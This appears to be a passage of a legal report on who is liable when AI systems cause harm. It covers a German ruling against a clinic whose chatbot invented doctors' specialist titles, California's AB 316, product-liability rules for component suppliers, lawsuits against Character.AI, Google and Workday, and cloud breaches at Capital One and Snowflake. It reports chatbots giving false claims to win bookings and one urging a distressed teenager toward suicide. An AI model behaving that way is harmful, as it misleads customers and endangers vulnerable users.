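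The association sued under Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading commercial acts that could lead consumers to decisions they would not otherwise make. It therefore did not have to show that any patient had believed the chatbot. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that cases of this type start in a higher regional court, so the Higher Regional Court of Hamm was the first to hear it.

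Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so its answers involved no human decision. It said that an outside firm, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot, and had used only material such as Aesthetify's own web pages, which contained no false claims about the directors' titles. Aesthetify therefore argued that it had no reason to expect the error. It added that people know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles.

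The court rejected all of this on 12 May 2026. It held that a business can act through technical means, relying on a 2021 Federal Court of Justice ruling about software that generated contracts from users' answers. That software might have differed from the chatbot because it assembled text written by people, but it also worked without human involvement in each case. Aesthetify and its contractor had decided to put the chatbot online in that form, and the easy repair showed that the company had enough control over it.

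Aesthetify also tried to rely on the rules for businesses such as online marketplaces, which are liable for other people's infringements only if they fail in a duty to check or intervene. The court replied that the chatbot was not a third party, so its misleading statements were Aesthetify's own.

The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the marketplace rules. People considering a cosmetic procedure predictably ask whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it had employed. Aesthetify or its contractor should have realised that the chatbot might invent an answer, and the Act makes a business responsible for its contractors. The court also did not accept that consumers generally distrust chatbots, reasoning that Aesthetify would hardly have installed one to talk to them if they did.

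The court prohibited Aesthetify from making the three claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and ordered it to pay the €260 and the costs of the case. The judgment is against the doctors' company, although DLA Piper's headline refers to doctors being held liable. The court also gave Aesthetify permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions were new. DLA Piper describes the case as already on appeal, which the judgment does not confirm. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final in June 2026.

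### Why the deployer answers

Under both rulings, a business is responsible for the information its own website gives customers, whoever supplied the software. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Munich court similarly ruled that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, are Google's own words. But Google makes and runs that system itself, so the court did not have to consider the role of an outside supplier.

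The Hamm court gave most weight to the deployer's control over the chatbot. Aesthetify could stop the false answers with an instruction and a word filter, without retraining a language model, much as Microsoft could block prompts in Copilot Designer without a new model from OpenAI. The deployer also decides whether to have a chatbot and can switch it off.

The deployer also gains from the chatbot. Aesthetify's chatbot tried to book an appointment after every false answer. If a receptionist had done the same, few people would expect the company to keep the bookings without being responsible for the false answers.

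Customers usually don't know who the suppliers are. Moffatt used a website under Air Canada's name and had no way of knowing whose software produced the reply. If the law had required Moffatt to identify and sue that supplier, the $880 claim would probably not have been worth bringing. Air Canada would know of any supplier and could negotiate in advance over who pays for mistakes.

### California's limit on blaming the AI

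When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, California law bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, approved in October 2025, added this rule to the state's Civil Code, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces the text.

These three verbs cover most of the application stack. In the tutoring example, they would apply to the model maker, the filter company, the school-software firm and probably a school that used the chatbot with its pupils. A cloud company that only rented out the computers could argue that it had done none of the three.

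The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant using the autonomy defence successfully. It cited the Air Canada case as an example of an attempt. Following a BBC article, it attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but the words are Rivers's summary of the airline's position.

AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, and the plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, amendments in September 2025 clarified that the law allows all three kinds of evidence, along with any other affirmative defence.

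If Aesthetify faced a damages claim in California, AB 316 would prevent it from defending itself by saying that the chatbot had acted alone. It could still try to prove that nobody could have foreseen the answer or that Curia was to blame. The argument about foreseeability may be hard to separate from the one the law forbids, since a lawyer who can't say "the AI did it by itself" may say instead that no reasonable company could have predicted what it would do. The practical effect of AB 316 will depend partly on how readily judges accept that argument.

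### What the customer's victory leaves open

Neither ruling divides the cost between deployer and supplier. Curia was not a party to the Hamm case. The association said it did not know whether Aesthetify's account of Curia's work was true, and the court did not need to find out, because Aesthetify was liable either way. To recover its losses, Aesthetify would have to show separately that Curia had broken their contract. It might fail if, for example, the contract left testing to Aesthetify. (The CrowdStrike outage later in this report shows how contract terms can limit such a claim.)

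A deployer might also try to protect itself through its terms with customers. Air Canada said that its tariff, the contract governing its fares, excluded liability, but it did not submit the relevant part as evidence, so Rivers did not decide whether such a term would have protected the airline. The Hamm court left open whether a business is liable when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question.

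DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards effectively strict liability for chatbots' statements. That fits the Hamm court's main reasoning, because even careful testing would not have excused a misleading answer there. It fits *Moffatt* less well, because that case was decided on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. Rivers had little reason to look closely at Air Canada's precautions, since the airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot. A company with records showing that it tested its chatbot regularly and corrected errors quickly would have a better argument.

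Both rulings are harder to apply to injuries. Moffatt's loss was the difference between two prices, and a screenshot proved what the chatbot had said. A family whose child has harmed herself after talking to a chatbot must show that its replies contributed to an injury that may have had many other causes. The replies may also contain nothing false. Tessa's diet advice would have suited some adults, and a tutoring chatbot might answer a distressed pupil kindly and accurately but never mention a helpline.

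Such cases depend on ordinary negligence or product liability, and families in the United States have also begun to bring them directly against AI companies. In Germany, *Wer steht ein für das, was die KI sagt oder empfiehlt?* (2026), an article in the dental magazine ZWP Zahnarzt Wirtschaft Praxis, connects the Hamm ruling with AI that helps with diagnosis and treatment planning, where a wrong recommendation could injure a patient. The ruling makes it harder for a practice to deny responsibility for what its software tells patients, but it does not settle what the practice would owe a patient who was hurt.

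### Could a small deployer have found the fault?

Both companies could have checked their chatbots' answers without access to the model. Aesthetify could probably have found its chatbot's fault in minutes, because the chatbot gave false answers to three plain questions on one day and the directors knew their own qualifications. Air Canada could have compared its chatbot's answers with its policy pages.

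Rarer errors are much harder to find. If a chatbot gives a false answer to a question once in 100 attempts, a tester would have to ask the question about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error, and that tests only one wording. A small clinic could run that many tests on its doctors' titles and its prices, but not on everything a patient might ask.

A quick repair can also cause new errors. Aesthetify's filter removes the word *Facharzt* even when the chatbot is describing a doctor who holds the title, and it may miss the same false claim when it is worded differently. Blocking the subject and directing patients to the doctors' profiles would be safer than trying to correct every answer.

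The school-software firm has a harder task, because a gap in a bought-in self-harm filter is much harder to find than a wrong answer about fees. The Hamm court's alternative reasoning allows for this, because a business's duties under the marketplace rules depend partly on the danger and the effort needed to prevent it. But the court also held Aesthetify responsible for what its contractor should have foreseen, so a small firm that hires an expert may have to answer for mistakes that only the expert could have noticed.

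## Character.AI, Google and Workday: when a supplier can be sued

Air Canada and Aesthetify could not escape liability by blaming their chatbots. An injured person may also want to sue a company further up the supply chain, because it could have prevented the harm or because the deployer cannot pay. US courts have let two such claims past the first stage. One was against Google, over technology in the chatbot app Character.AI, and the other is against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. Neither claim has led to a final decision that the supplier is liable.

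### The rule for component suppliers

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many state courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 5, a component supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product in either of two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
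- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

A company that sells a sound part and has no such role in the design is generally not liable, even if the finished product is dangerous.

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corp.* (Drowota, 2001), a case about a disabled safety device. McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses at a Sharp microwave-oven factory. Each press, made by Komatsu, had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. The line's layout, which another company had drawn up to Sharp's specifications, put an unloading robot in the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain off. Davis reached in to remove scrap, a colleague restarted the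 line, and the press crushed his hand.

A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu because the press itself was not defective. When an appeals court asked whether Tennessee law included the component rule, Drowota answered that it did and that every court to consider the rule had adopted it. California applies much the same rule, according to the notes to its model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*.

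Under the official comments on section 5, substantial participation can mean designing a part specially for the product, helping to change the product so that it accepts the part, or playing a large role in choosing the part. Building a part to the buyer's specification is not enough, and neither is technical advice on its own.

The rule also affects claims between companies. *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the *Florida Bar Journal*, describes a Texas case in which an injured driver sued the maker of his garbage truck, which then tried to recover its losses from the seat's manufacturer. The truck maker had chosen the seat, and the driver's own expert said it was not defective, so the truck maker's claim failed. An integrator may therefore be unable to recover its losses from a supplier even when there is no liability cap.

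### A model maker and a filter company under the rule

Suppose that a court accepts the tutoring chatbot's model and self-harm filter as products, which is itself open to dispute. These are the kinds of facts that would matter under section 5:

| | Model maker | Filter company |
|---|---|---|
| Defective component | The model encourages self-harm in long conversations, and a practical change in training would have prevented it | The classifier scores plain statements of suicidal intent near zero, and a better design was available |
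| Participation in the design | Its engineers adapt the model for teenagers and help write the tutor's instructions | Its staff set the threshold and decide which messages the filter checks |
| Probably not enough | It sells standard access and publishes general advice | It sells a standard filter and leaves the threshold to the customer |

A 10% miss rate would not prove the filter was defective, since no classifier catches everything. Courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, or whether the supplier failed to warn about it. If the girl's message scored 0.05 and an affordable change would have raised the score to 0.9, her family would have evidence of a design defect. If an unannounced update made the firm's old threshold unsafe, the family could argue that the filter company failed to warn the firm.

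The model maker's liability depends in large part on how general the fault is. A model that gives dangerous advice to a distressed user in almost any product could be defective in itself, but one that is only too frank for a thirteen-year-old probably isn't, because the same frankness may be useful to an adult.

The participation route also requires the integration to cause the defect. Suppose the filter company's staff advised the firm to check only pupils' messages, and an unchecked reply then harmed a pupil. The family could argue that the company helped design an unsafe product around a classifier that itself worked properly. If the staff had only answered a technical question, the company would have a good defence.

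If both parts are sound and neither supplier helped to combine them, section 5 leaves only the school-software firm to sue. As the integrator, that firm therefore bears the risk that both parts miss the same messages.

*The Buck Stops Here* notes that section 5 may not protect a component seller that knows much more than its customer about the dangers of a particular use, or one whose customer is clearly ignorant of them. OpenAI's public warning that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations could help either side in such a dispute, because it shows both that the company knew of the problem and that it told customers.

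No court appears to have ruled on whether the supplier of a separate moderation service is liable for harm caused by content its filter missed. The claims against Google and Workday are the closest guides, but both companies allegedly did much more than sell a filter.

### A death and a claim against two companies

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and other roles. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised his mother's account of what followed. He became attached to a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, grew withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. On 28 February 2024 (the order misprints the year as 2025),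 he asked the chatbot what it would say if he could "come home right now", and it urged him to. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death or what Google had contributed to it.

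The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability did not apply. US courts generally do not treat ideas and words as products, and they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design, not the information in it.

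Garcia complained about what the chatbots said and how the company had built the app. The app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems and did not let users exclude indecent content. Its chatbots imitated human habits such as stuttering. Conway ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

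Under Conway's approach, a missing age check or content filter can be a design defect even if nobody can sue over the words of a reply themselves. Claims about design and claims about words may be hard to separate at trial, since a filter is only useful if some of the words it blocks are harmful. The defendants also argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred all the claims, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech.

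### Google's alleged part in the app

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google. According to Garcia's complaint, Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two men left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing, including specialised chips, in return for a note it could convert into shares. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence for the company's model, and rehired both founders.

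Garcia argued that Google was a component maker. Conway accepted that Google would not be one if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. She cited a case in which the original maker of a drug had not supplied a "component" to a generic manufacturer that copied its label. This reasoning would protect a company that publishes research, but it might not protect one that releases a complete model for anyone to download.

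Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. Conway found that this "considerable level of involvement" could amount to substantial participation. Garcia alleged that the model's human-like manner was a defect that led Sewell to read too much into the model's words. These allegations covered the elements of section 5, so the claim survived.

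This reasoning is weakest where it relies on cloud services. An app also needs electricity, but the power company doesn't help design it. Garcia's case was stronger because she also alleged that Google had contributed technology, and Conway noted elsewhere in her order that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. A company that rented standard servers to the school-software firm would have a much better defence.

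Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing by Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, beyond routine business services, but the defendant need not have supplied a component. Garcia cited Google's research on the dangers of LaMDA as evidence of knowledge. At trial she would have had to show that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product, not just that Google knew an earlier model had risks.

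Google denied having created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025). Google also said that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate". One of Garcia's lawyers, Matt Bergman, called the ruling on component makers "historic" in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

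The case settled in January 2026, so no jury decided which of these accounts was right. Conway's order shows that a claim against a technology supplier can survive a motion to dismiss. It does not establish that Google supplied a defective component, and it does not bind other courts.

### Workday as the employer's agent

Companies pay Workday for software that collects and screens job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and received only rejections. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

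His case is based on three federal laws rather than product liability. These laws prohibit employers from discriminating by race, age, disability and other traits, and each defines "employer" to include an employer's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted in July 2024 that Workday could be such an agent. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that an agent can be liable in its own right when an employer hands it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, even if software does the rejecting.

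Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know the tool does this. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin observed that if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. She held that the word "agent" in the statutes exists to close this accountability gap.

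She also said that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program does not participate in the decision. The email company that delivers the rejections is not an agent either. Workday was different because its tools allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others.

In the 2024 ruling, Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers, and that it had discriminated on purpose. She let him proceed with a claim of *disparate impact*, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The rejections and the allegations about biased training data made that claim plausible enough.

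A moderation supplier could conceivably face a similar claim if an employer used its filter in hiring. The audit by Hartmann and colleagues found that words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate scores of five moderation services. If an employer let such a filter reject applicants automatically, the supplier might resemble Workday. If the employer received only a score and made its own rule, the supplier could argue that it was closer to the spreadsheet maker. In the tutoring example, the agency theory would not help the girl's family, because it comes from the wording of employment laws.

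### From one applicant to a nationwide case

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective action, which lets other applicants choose to join the age claim. The order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI had not recommended. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period, but the group includes only people whom the AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened.

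Workday argued that it did not recommend or screen out anyone and that customers could turn its AI features off. Lin pointed to a tool that rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job posting as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A low score could count as denying a recommendation even if the employer made the final decision. She left the exact definition for later, and Workday can still ask her to break up the collective once both sides have gathered evidence.

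Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the case, according to *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026) by Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb, the lawyers behind it. Mobley has also asked to represent a class of applicants, and that request was still pending when Law360 published *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

In the latest known ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin let applicants from outside California pursue claims under California law because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also kept a claim that the software could screen out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not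 followed the correct procedure to add it. Workday says the claims are false, that its tools look only at qualifications and that it tests them rigorously. There are no reports of a court finding that the software discriminated.

Federal support for this type of claim has weakened. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, backed Mobley in 2024. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order applies to agencies, so Mobley's lawsuit could continue, but other applicants may have to rely more on private lawsuits.

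### Whose part caused the disadvantage?

Even if Mobley proves that older applicants did worse, he and Workday may disagree about why. Much can depend on the cut-off an employer adds, as in Sharma and Molamohammadi's example of the CV-reading program.

Suppose a matching tool gives these results:

| Match | Applicants over 40 | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 20% |
| Good or fair | 60% | 60% |
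| Low | 30% | 20% |

An employer that rejects only applicants with low scores would keep 70% of older applicants and 80% of younger ones. One that considers only strong matches would keep 10% and 20%, so an older applicant would be half as likely to be considered as a younger one. The supplier could blame most of that difference on the second employer's cut-off, and the employer could answer that the scores already favoured younger people.

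Workday told the court that one of its tools only connects employers to other companies' AI features. Mobley alleges that this tool learns from employers' choices and recommends fewer people from groups those employers disfavour. Lin left for a later stage the question of whether employers' preferences or Workday's algorithms caused any disadvantage. An outside assessment could add a third cause.

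The evidence is also spread across several companies. Workday hosts the applications, but its contracts generally bar it from viewing applicants' confidential data without a court order. This protects privacy but may make it harder for Workday to check how its tools treat older applicants in practice. An employer can see its own applicants and decisions but not those of other employers, where the same pattern may appear.

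### How far up the chain should liability reach?

The main argument for suing suppliers is that only the model maker can retrain its model, and one repair can protect the users of every product built on it. If courts hold only deployers liable, hundreds of firms may each add a filter for a fault that one supplier could have removed. Liability would also discourage a supplier from keeping quiet about a known weakness.

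The main argument against supplier liability is that suppliers often don't know how customers will use their parts. Courts that support the component rule fear that a supplier would need experts in every customer's line of business. Careful customers would also pay more. If the filter company expected to pay a $500,000 award once in every 20 customer-years, it would need to collect an extra $25,000 a year from each customer on average. For a school-software firm that pays $40,000 a year, that is an increase of more than 60%. The filter company might instead stop selling to companies that make products for children.

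Many AI suppliers have a weaker excuse than a maker of machine parts for not knowing how customers use their products. Unlike a metal press that has left the factory, a hosted model stays on its supplier's computers, and every request passes through them. The supplier can ask what a customer is building and can suspend its account, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. A company that releases a model for download can do neither once somebody has copied it. Even with a hosted model, confidentiality terms may limit what the supplier can examine.

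It would therefore make sense to tie a supplier's liability to what it knew and what it could change. Section 5 partly does this, because whether the supplier took part in the design affects its liability. It works less well for a model maker that takes no part in designing a toy but keeps supplying the model to a customer it knows is selling the toy to three-year-olds.

### When the deployer cannot pay

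*The Buck Stops Here* considers the case where the manufacturer is bankrupt and section 5 protects the component supplier. It argues that this risk exists in most product lawsuits and does not justify suing a supplier merely because it has money. That is fair if the supplier did nothing wrong, but if it shares the blame, its ability to pay may determine whether the victim receives anything.

If Character Technologies had gone bankrupt before Garcia's case settled, her claim against Google might have become much more valuable than her claim against the app's maker. In a US bankruptcy, secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first, and people with injury claims usually share whatever is left with other creditors.

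The tutoring example shows how much can depend on the supplier. Suppose a court sets the family's loss at $1 million and finds the school-software firm and the filter company equally responsible. The school-software firm is bankrupt and uninsured, and pays its creditors 5 cents on the dollar.

| Rule on the filter company's liability | Family receives | Filter company's final cost |
|---|---|---|
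| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $975,000 |
| Liable only for its own half | $525,000 | $500,000 |
| Not liable | $50,000 | $0 |

In the first row, the filter company pays the whole award and recovers only $25,000 of the $500,000 that the school-software firm owes it. This protects the family but makes one supplier pay for nearly all of a failure that was half its fault. States differ on which of the first two rows they follow, and Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. Requiring deployers to carry insurance would avoid some of this unfairness, although premiums could be high for a small firm.

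### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle some of these questions nationally. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

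In the tutoring example, the model maker could no longer argue that its model was merely a service. The filter company might count as the developer of its own classifier, in which case the family could sue it directly if the classifier was defective. The bill would help less when two sound parts fail together, because the family would still need to show which developer's system was defective, or that the school-software firm had changed one of the systems enough to become liable.

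The AI LEAD Act is still a proposal. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

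## The Capital One breach: shared responsibility in cloud computing

Cloud companies try to divide responsibility before any harm happens, whereas Garcia and Mobley asked courts to divide it afterwards. A cloud company publishes a *shared responsibility model*, which divides security tasks between the company and its customers. AI suppliers have begun to publish similar documents about models and filters. The cloud version was tested in 2019, when a hacker stole the data of about 100 million people from Capital One, an American bank that stored it on Amazon's cloud. Capital One paid a total of $270 million in a penalty and a settlement. Amazon denied all liability and is not known to have paid anything.

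### Amazon's dividing line

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, protects its buildings, hardware and networks, and the software that lets many customers share one machine. Customers protect what they put in the cloud. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* calls Amazon's part security "of" the cloud and the customers' part security "in" the cloud.

The customer's responsibilities depend on which service it rents. A company that rents a virtual machine through Amazon's EC2 service has to update the operating system, maintain the programs it installs and configure the firewall that Amazon supplies. If it uses Amazon's S3 storage service, Amazon runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer manages its data and decides who can access it. Microsoft divides responsibility in a similar way in its training page *Describe the shared responsibility model*.

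| Task | Rented machines | Managed platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Operating system | Customer | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Application | Customer | Customer | Cloud company |
| Data and who may see it | Customer | Customer | Customer |

If the school-software firm in the tutoring example runs a downloaded model on a rented machine, it has to install the security updates itself. If it uses a hosted model, the cloud company installs them. Either way, the firm decides which of its employees can read the pupils' chats.

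In AWS's account of shared responsibility, "shared" mostly means "divided". AWS lists software updates as a shared task, for example, but it updates only its own infrastructure, and customers update their own systems. It also leaves customers to work out how the division applies to the particular services they combine.

### How the data left the bank

Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, built a tool that searched for misconfigured AWS accounts. *Ex-Amazon cloud worker convicted of massive Capital One hack* (Burnson, 2022) reports that she broke into the accounts of more than 30 Amazon customers, stole data and used their computers to mine cryptocurrency. Capital One alerted the FBI, which arrested her in July 2019. A jury convicted her of seven federal crimes in 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*.

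The hacker got into Capital One's systems through a misconfigured web application firewall, a program that screens traffic to a website. Banking Dive reports that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The data came from credit-card applications filed between 2005 and 2019 and included names, birth dates, incomes and credit scores. For some people, it also included Social Security or bank account numbers.

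The attack used server-side request forgery, in which an outsider tricks a server into sending a request on the outsider's behalf. A machine rented from Amazon could request temporary credentials from an internal Amazon service. Thompson got the bank's firewall to make that request and used the credentials to access the bank's stored files.

Amazon makes the customer responsible for configuring the firewall and deciding which files the customer's credentials can open. But Amazon designed the service that handed out the credentials. The theft therefore involved both companies' areas of responsibility, even though the first mistake was the bank's.

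### The regulator's penalty

In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, fined Capital One $80 million. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), the bank had no effective process for assessing the risks when it was preparing to move to the cloud around 2015. The OCC also found that, after the move, the bank fell short on network security, preventing data loss and dealing with alerts. Its internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and its board did not hold managers to account for some that the auditors had raised. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings.

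The order mentions neither Amazon nor the firewall. The OCC focused less on one wrong setting than on whether the bank had the people and procedures to handle its share of the security responsibilities. An AI deployer could fail in the same way if it agrees to choose a filter's threshold but never decides who will test it.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes the fine as the first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach or a failure to follow the OCC's information-security guidelines. The money went to the US Treasury (OCC, 2020), so people whose data Thompson had stolen had to seek compensation separately.

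### The lawsuits against the bank and Amazon

People affected by the breach filed more than 60 lawsuits, which a judicial panel sent to one federal court in Virginia. They sued Capital One and Amazon for negligence, breach of contract and other wrongs. The bank's card applicants had never agreed to Amazon's division of tasks between itself and the bank. In September 2020 Judge Anthony Trenga allowed claims against both companies to proceed in part or in full, according to Mealey's (2020). Amazon remained in the case despite what Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) calls its "indirect relationship" to the events.

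The plaintiffs argued that Amazon had a duty to take reasonable care of their information because it should have secured its networks and known of the threats to Capital One's data, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021). It was uncertain whether even Capital One had such a duty. Judge Trenga asked the Virginia Supreme Court whether state law imposed one on the bank, apart from any contract, and that court declined to answer.

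Amazon asked for judgment without a trial in July 2021. Judge Trenga had heard the arguments but not yet ruled when the parties settled, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). The case therefore never established whether a cloud company owes a duty of care to its customer's customers.

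Capital One agreed to pay $190 million in a settlement that released both it and Amazon from further claims, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital One Reaches $190 Million Settlement*. Both companies denied liability, American Banker's *Capital One settles class-action cyber lawsuit for $190 million* reports. Divided among 98 million people, the fund comes to $1.94 each, before subtracting the lawyers' request for about $63 million in fees. But most people did not file claims, and those with documented losses could seek up to $25,000. Capital One also promised to change its security practices. Whether the bank could recover money from Amazon would have depended on their contract, including any liability cap.

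The lawsuit also shows how much work it can take to find out what a cloud provider and its customer each did. The plaintiffs' lawyers reviewed nearly 3 million pages from Amazon and Capital One and took 46 depositions from their witnesses. A single family suing over a tutoring chatbot could not afford an investigation on that scale.

Canadian courts have so far been less receptive to claims against the cloud company. In January 2024 the Ontario Court of Appeal refused to let a proposed class action against Capital One and AWS go ahead, according to MLT Aikins' *Data breach and privacy claims*. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Judgment* (2024) dismissed an application to appeal. However, British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld a class action against Capital One as the custodian of the data, according to Singh's *B.C. Court of Appeal upholds Privacy Act claims against Capital One* (2024).

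### Did Amazon's design contribute?

In October 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the FTC to investigate Amazon. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, quotes their argument that Amazon "knew, or should have known" that its cloud was vulnerable to request forgery, and so "shares some responsibility" for the theft. According to CIO Dive, the senators pointed out in their letter that Google and Microsoft had mandatory protections against the technique and Amazon did not. American Banker's *Senators ask FTC to probe Amazon actions in Capital One breach* reports that Wyden's office also released an August 2018 email that appeared to warn Amazon about the weakness.

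Amazon called the claim "baseless" and said the hacker had attacked a misconfigured Capital One firewall, according to SecureWorld. Amazon also argued that request forgery was only one of many steps in the attack and that the hacker could have used other methods, according to PubKGroup's *Senators push for FTC probe into Amazon over Capital One*.

Amazon was right that the bank could have prevented the theft by configuring its firewall properly, but this does not answer the senators' point that a second safeguard might have worked when the first one failed. The attacker might have succeeded with another method, but that does not help Amazon's case much either, because a protection that forces attackers to find a harder method will stop some of them.

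The break-ins at more than 30 customers partly support the senators' argument, because a mistake that many customers make may be too easy to make. But Thompson was searching for badly configured accounts, so the number of victims is weak evidence of how common such accounts were.

In November 2019 Amazon released a new version of its credentials service that made request forgery harder. At first, customers had to switch to it themselves. The FTC has announced no action against Amazon over the breach.

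### Snowflake and the missing second login step

Customers may also fail to use a protection that their supplier offers. In 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to log in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, a cloud data business. Victims included AT&T, Ticketmaster and the retailer Neiman Marcus. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found no evidence that the thieves had broken into Snowflake's own systems. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 potentially exposed organisations.

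The compromised accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Snowflake offered it, but users had to enrol themselves. In July 2024 Snowflake let administrators require it for every user in their company. That October the company made it the default for people using newly created accounts, and it later began phasing out password-only logins.

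If tasks are strictly divided, the customers were at fault for leaving accounts protected only by passwords. But Snowflake could change the default for all new customers at once, while existing customers each had to notice the risk and act. Suppliers of AI filters also choose between making a protection the default and leaving customers to turn it on. For example, developers have to request OpenAI's moderation scores.

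Customers have also paid some of the cost. Neiman Marcus settled claims in the Snowflake litigation, and the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana approved the agreement.

### How suppliers divide AI safety tasks

Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and how people use the application. Its general rule is that whoever performs a task is usually responsible for its security. The platform needs a safety system that checks the model's inputs and outputs, and Microsoft includes one in its Azure OpenAI service. The application needs another that inspects the material sent to the model and any connections to other software. A customer that builds its own application can rent Microsoft's content filter for this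 purpose.

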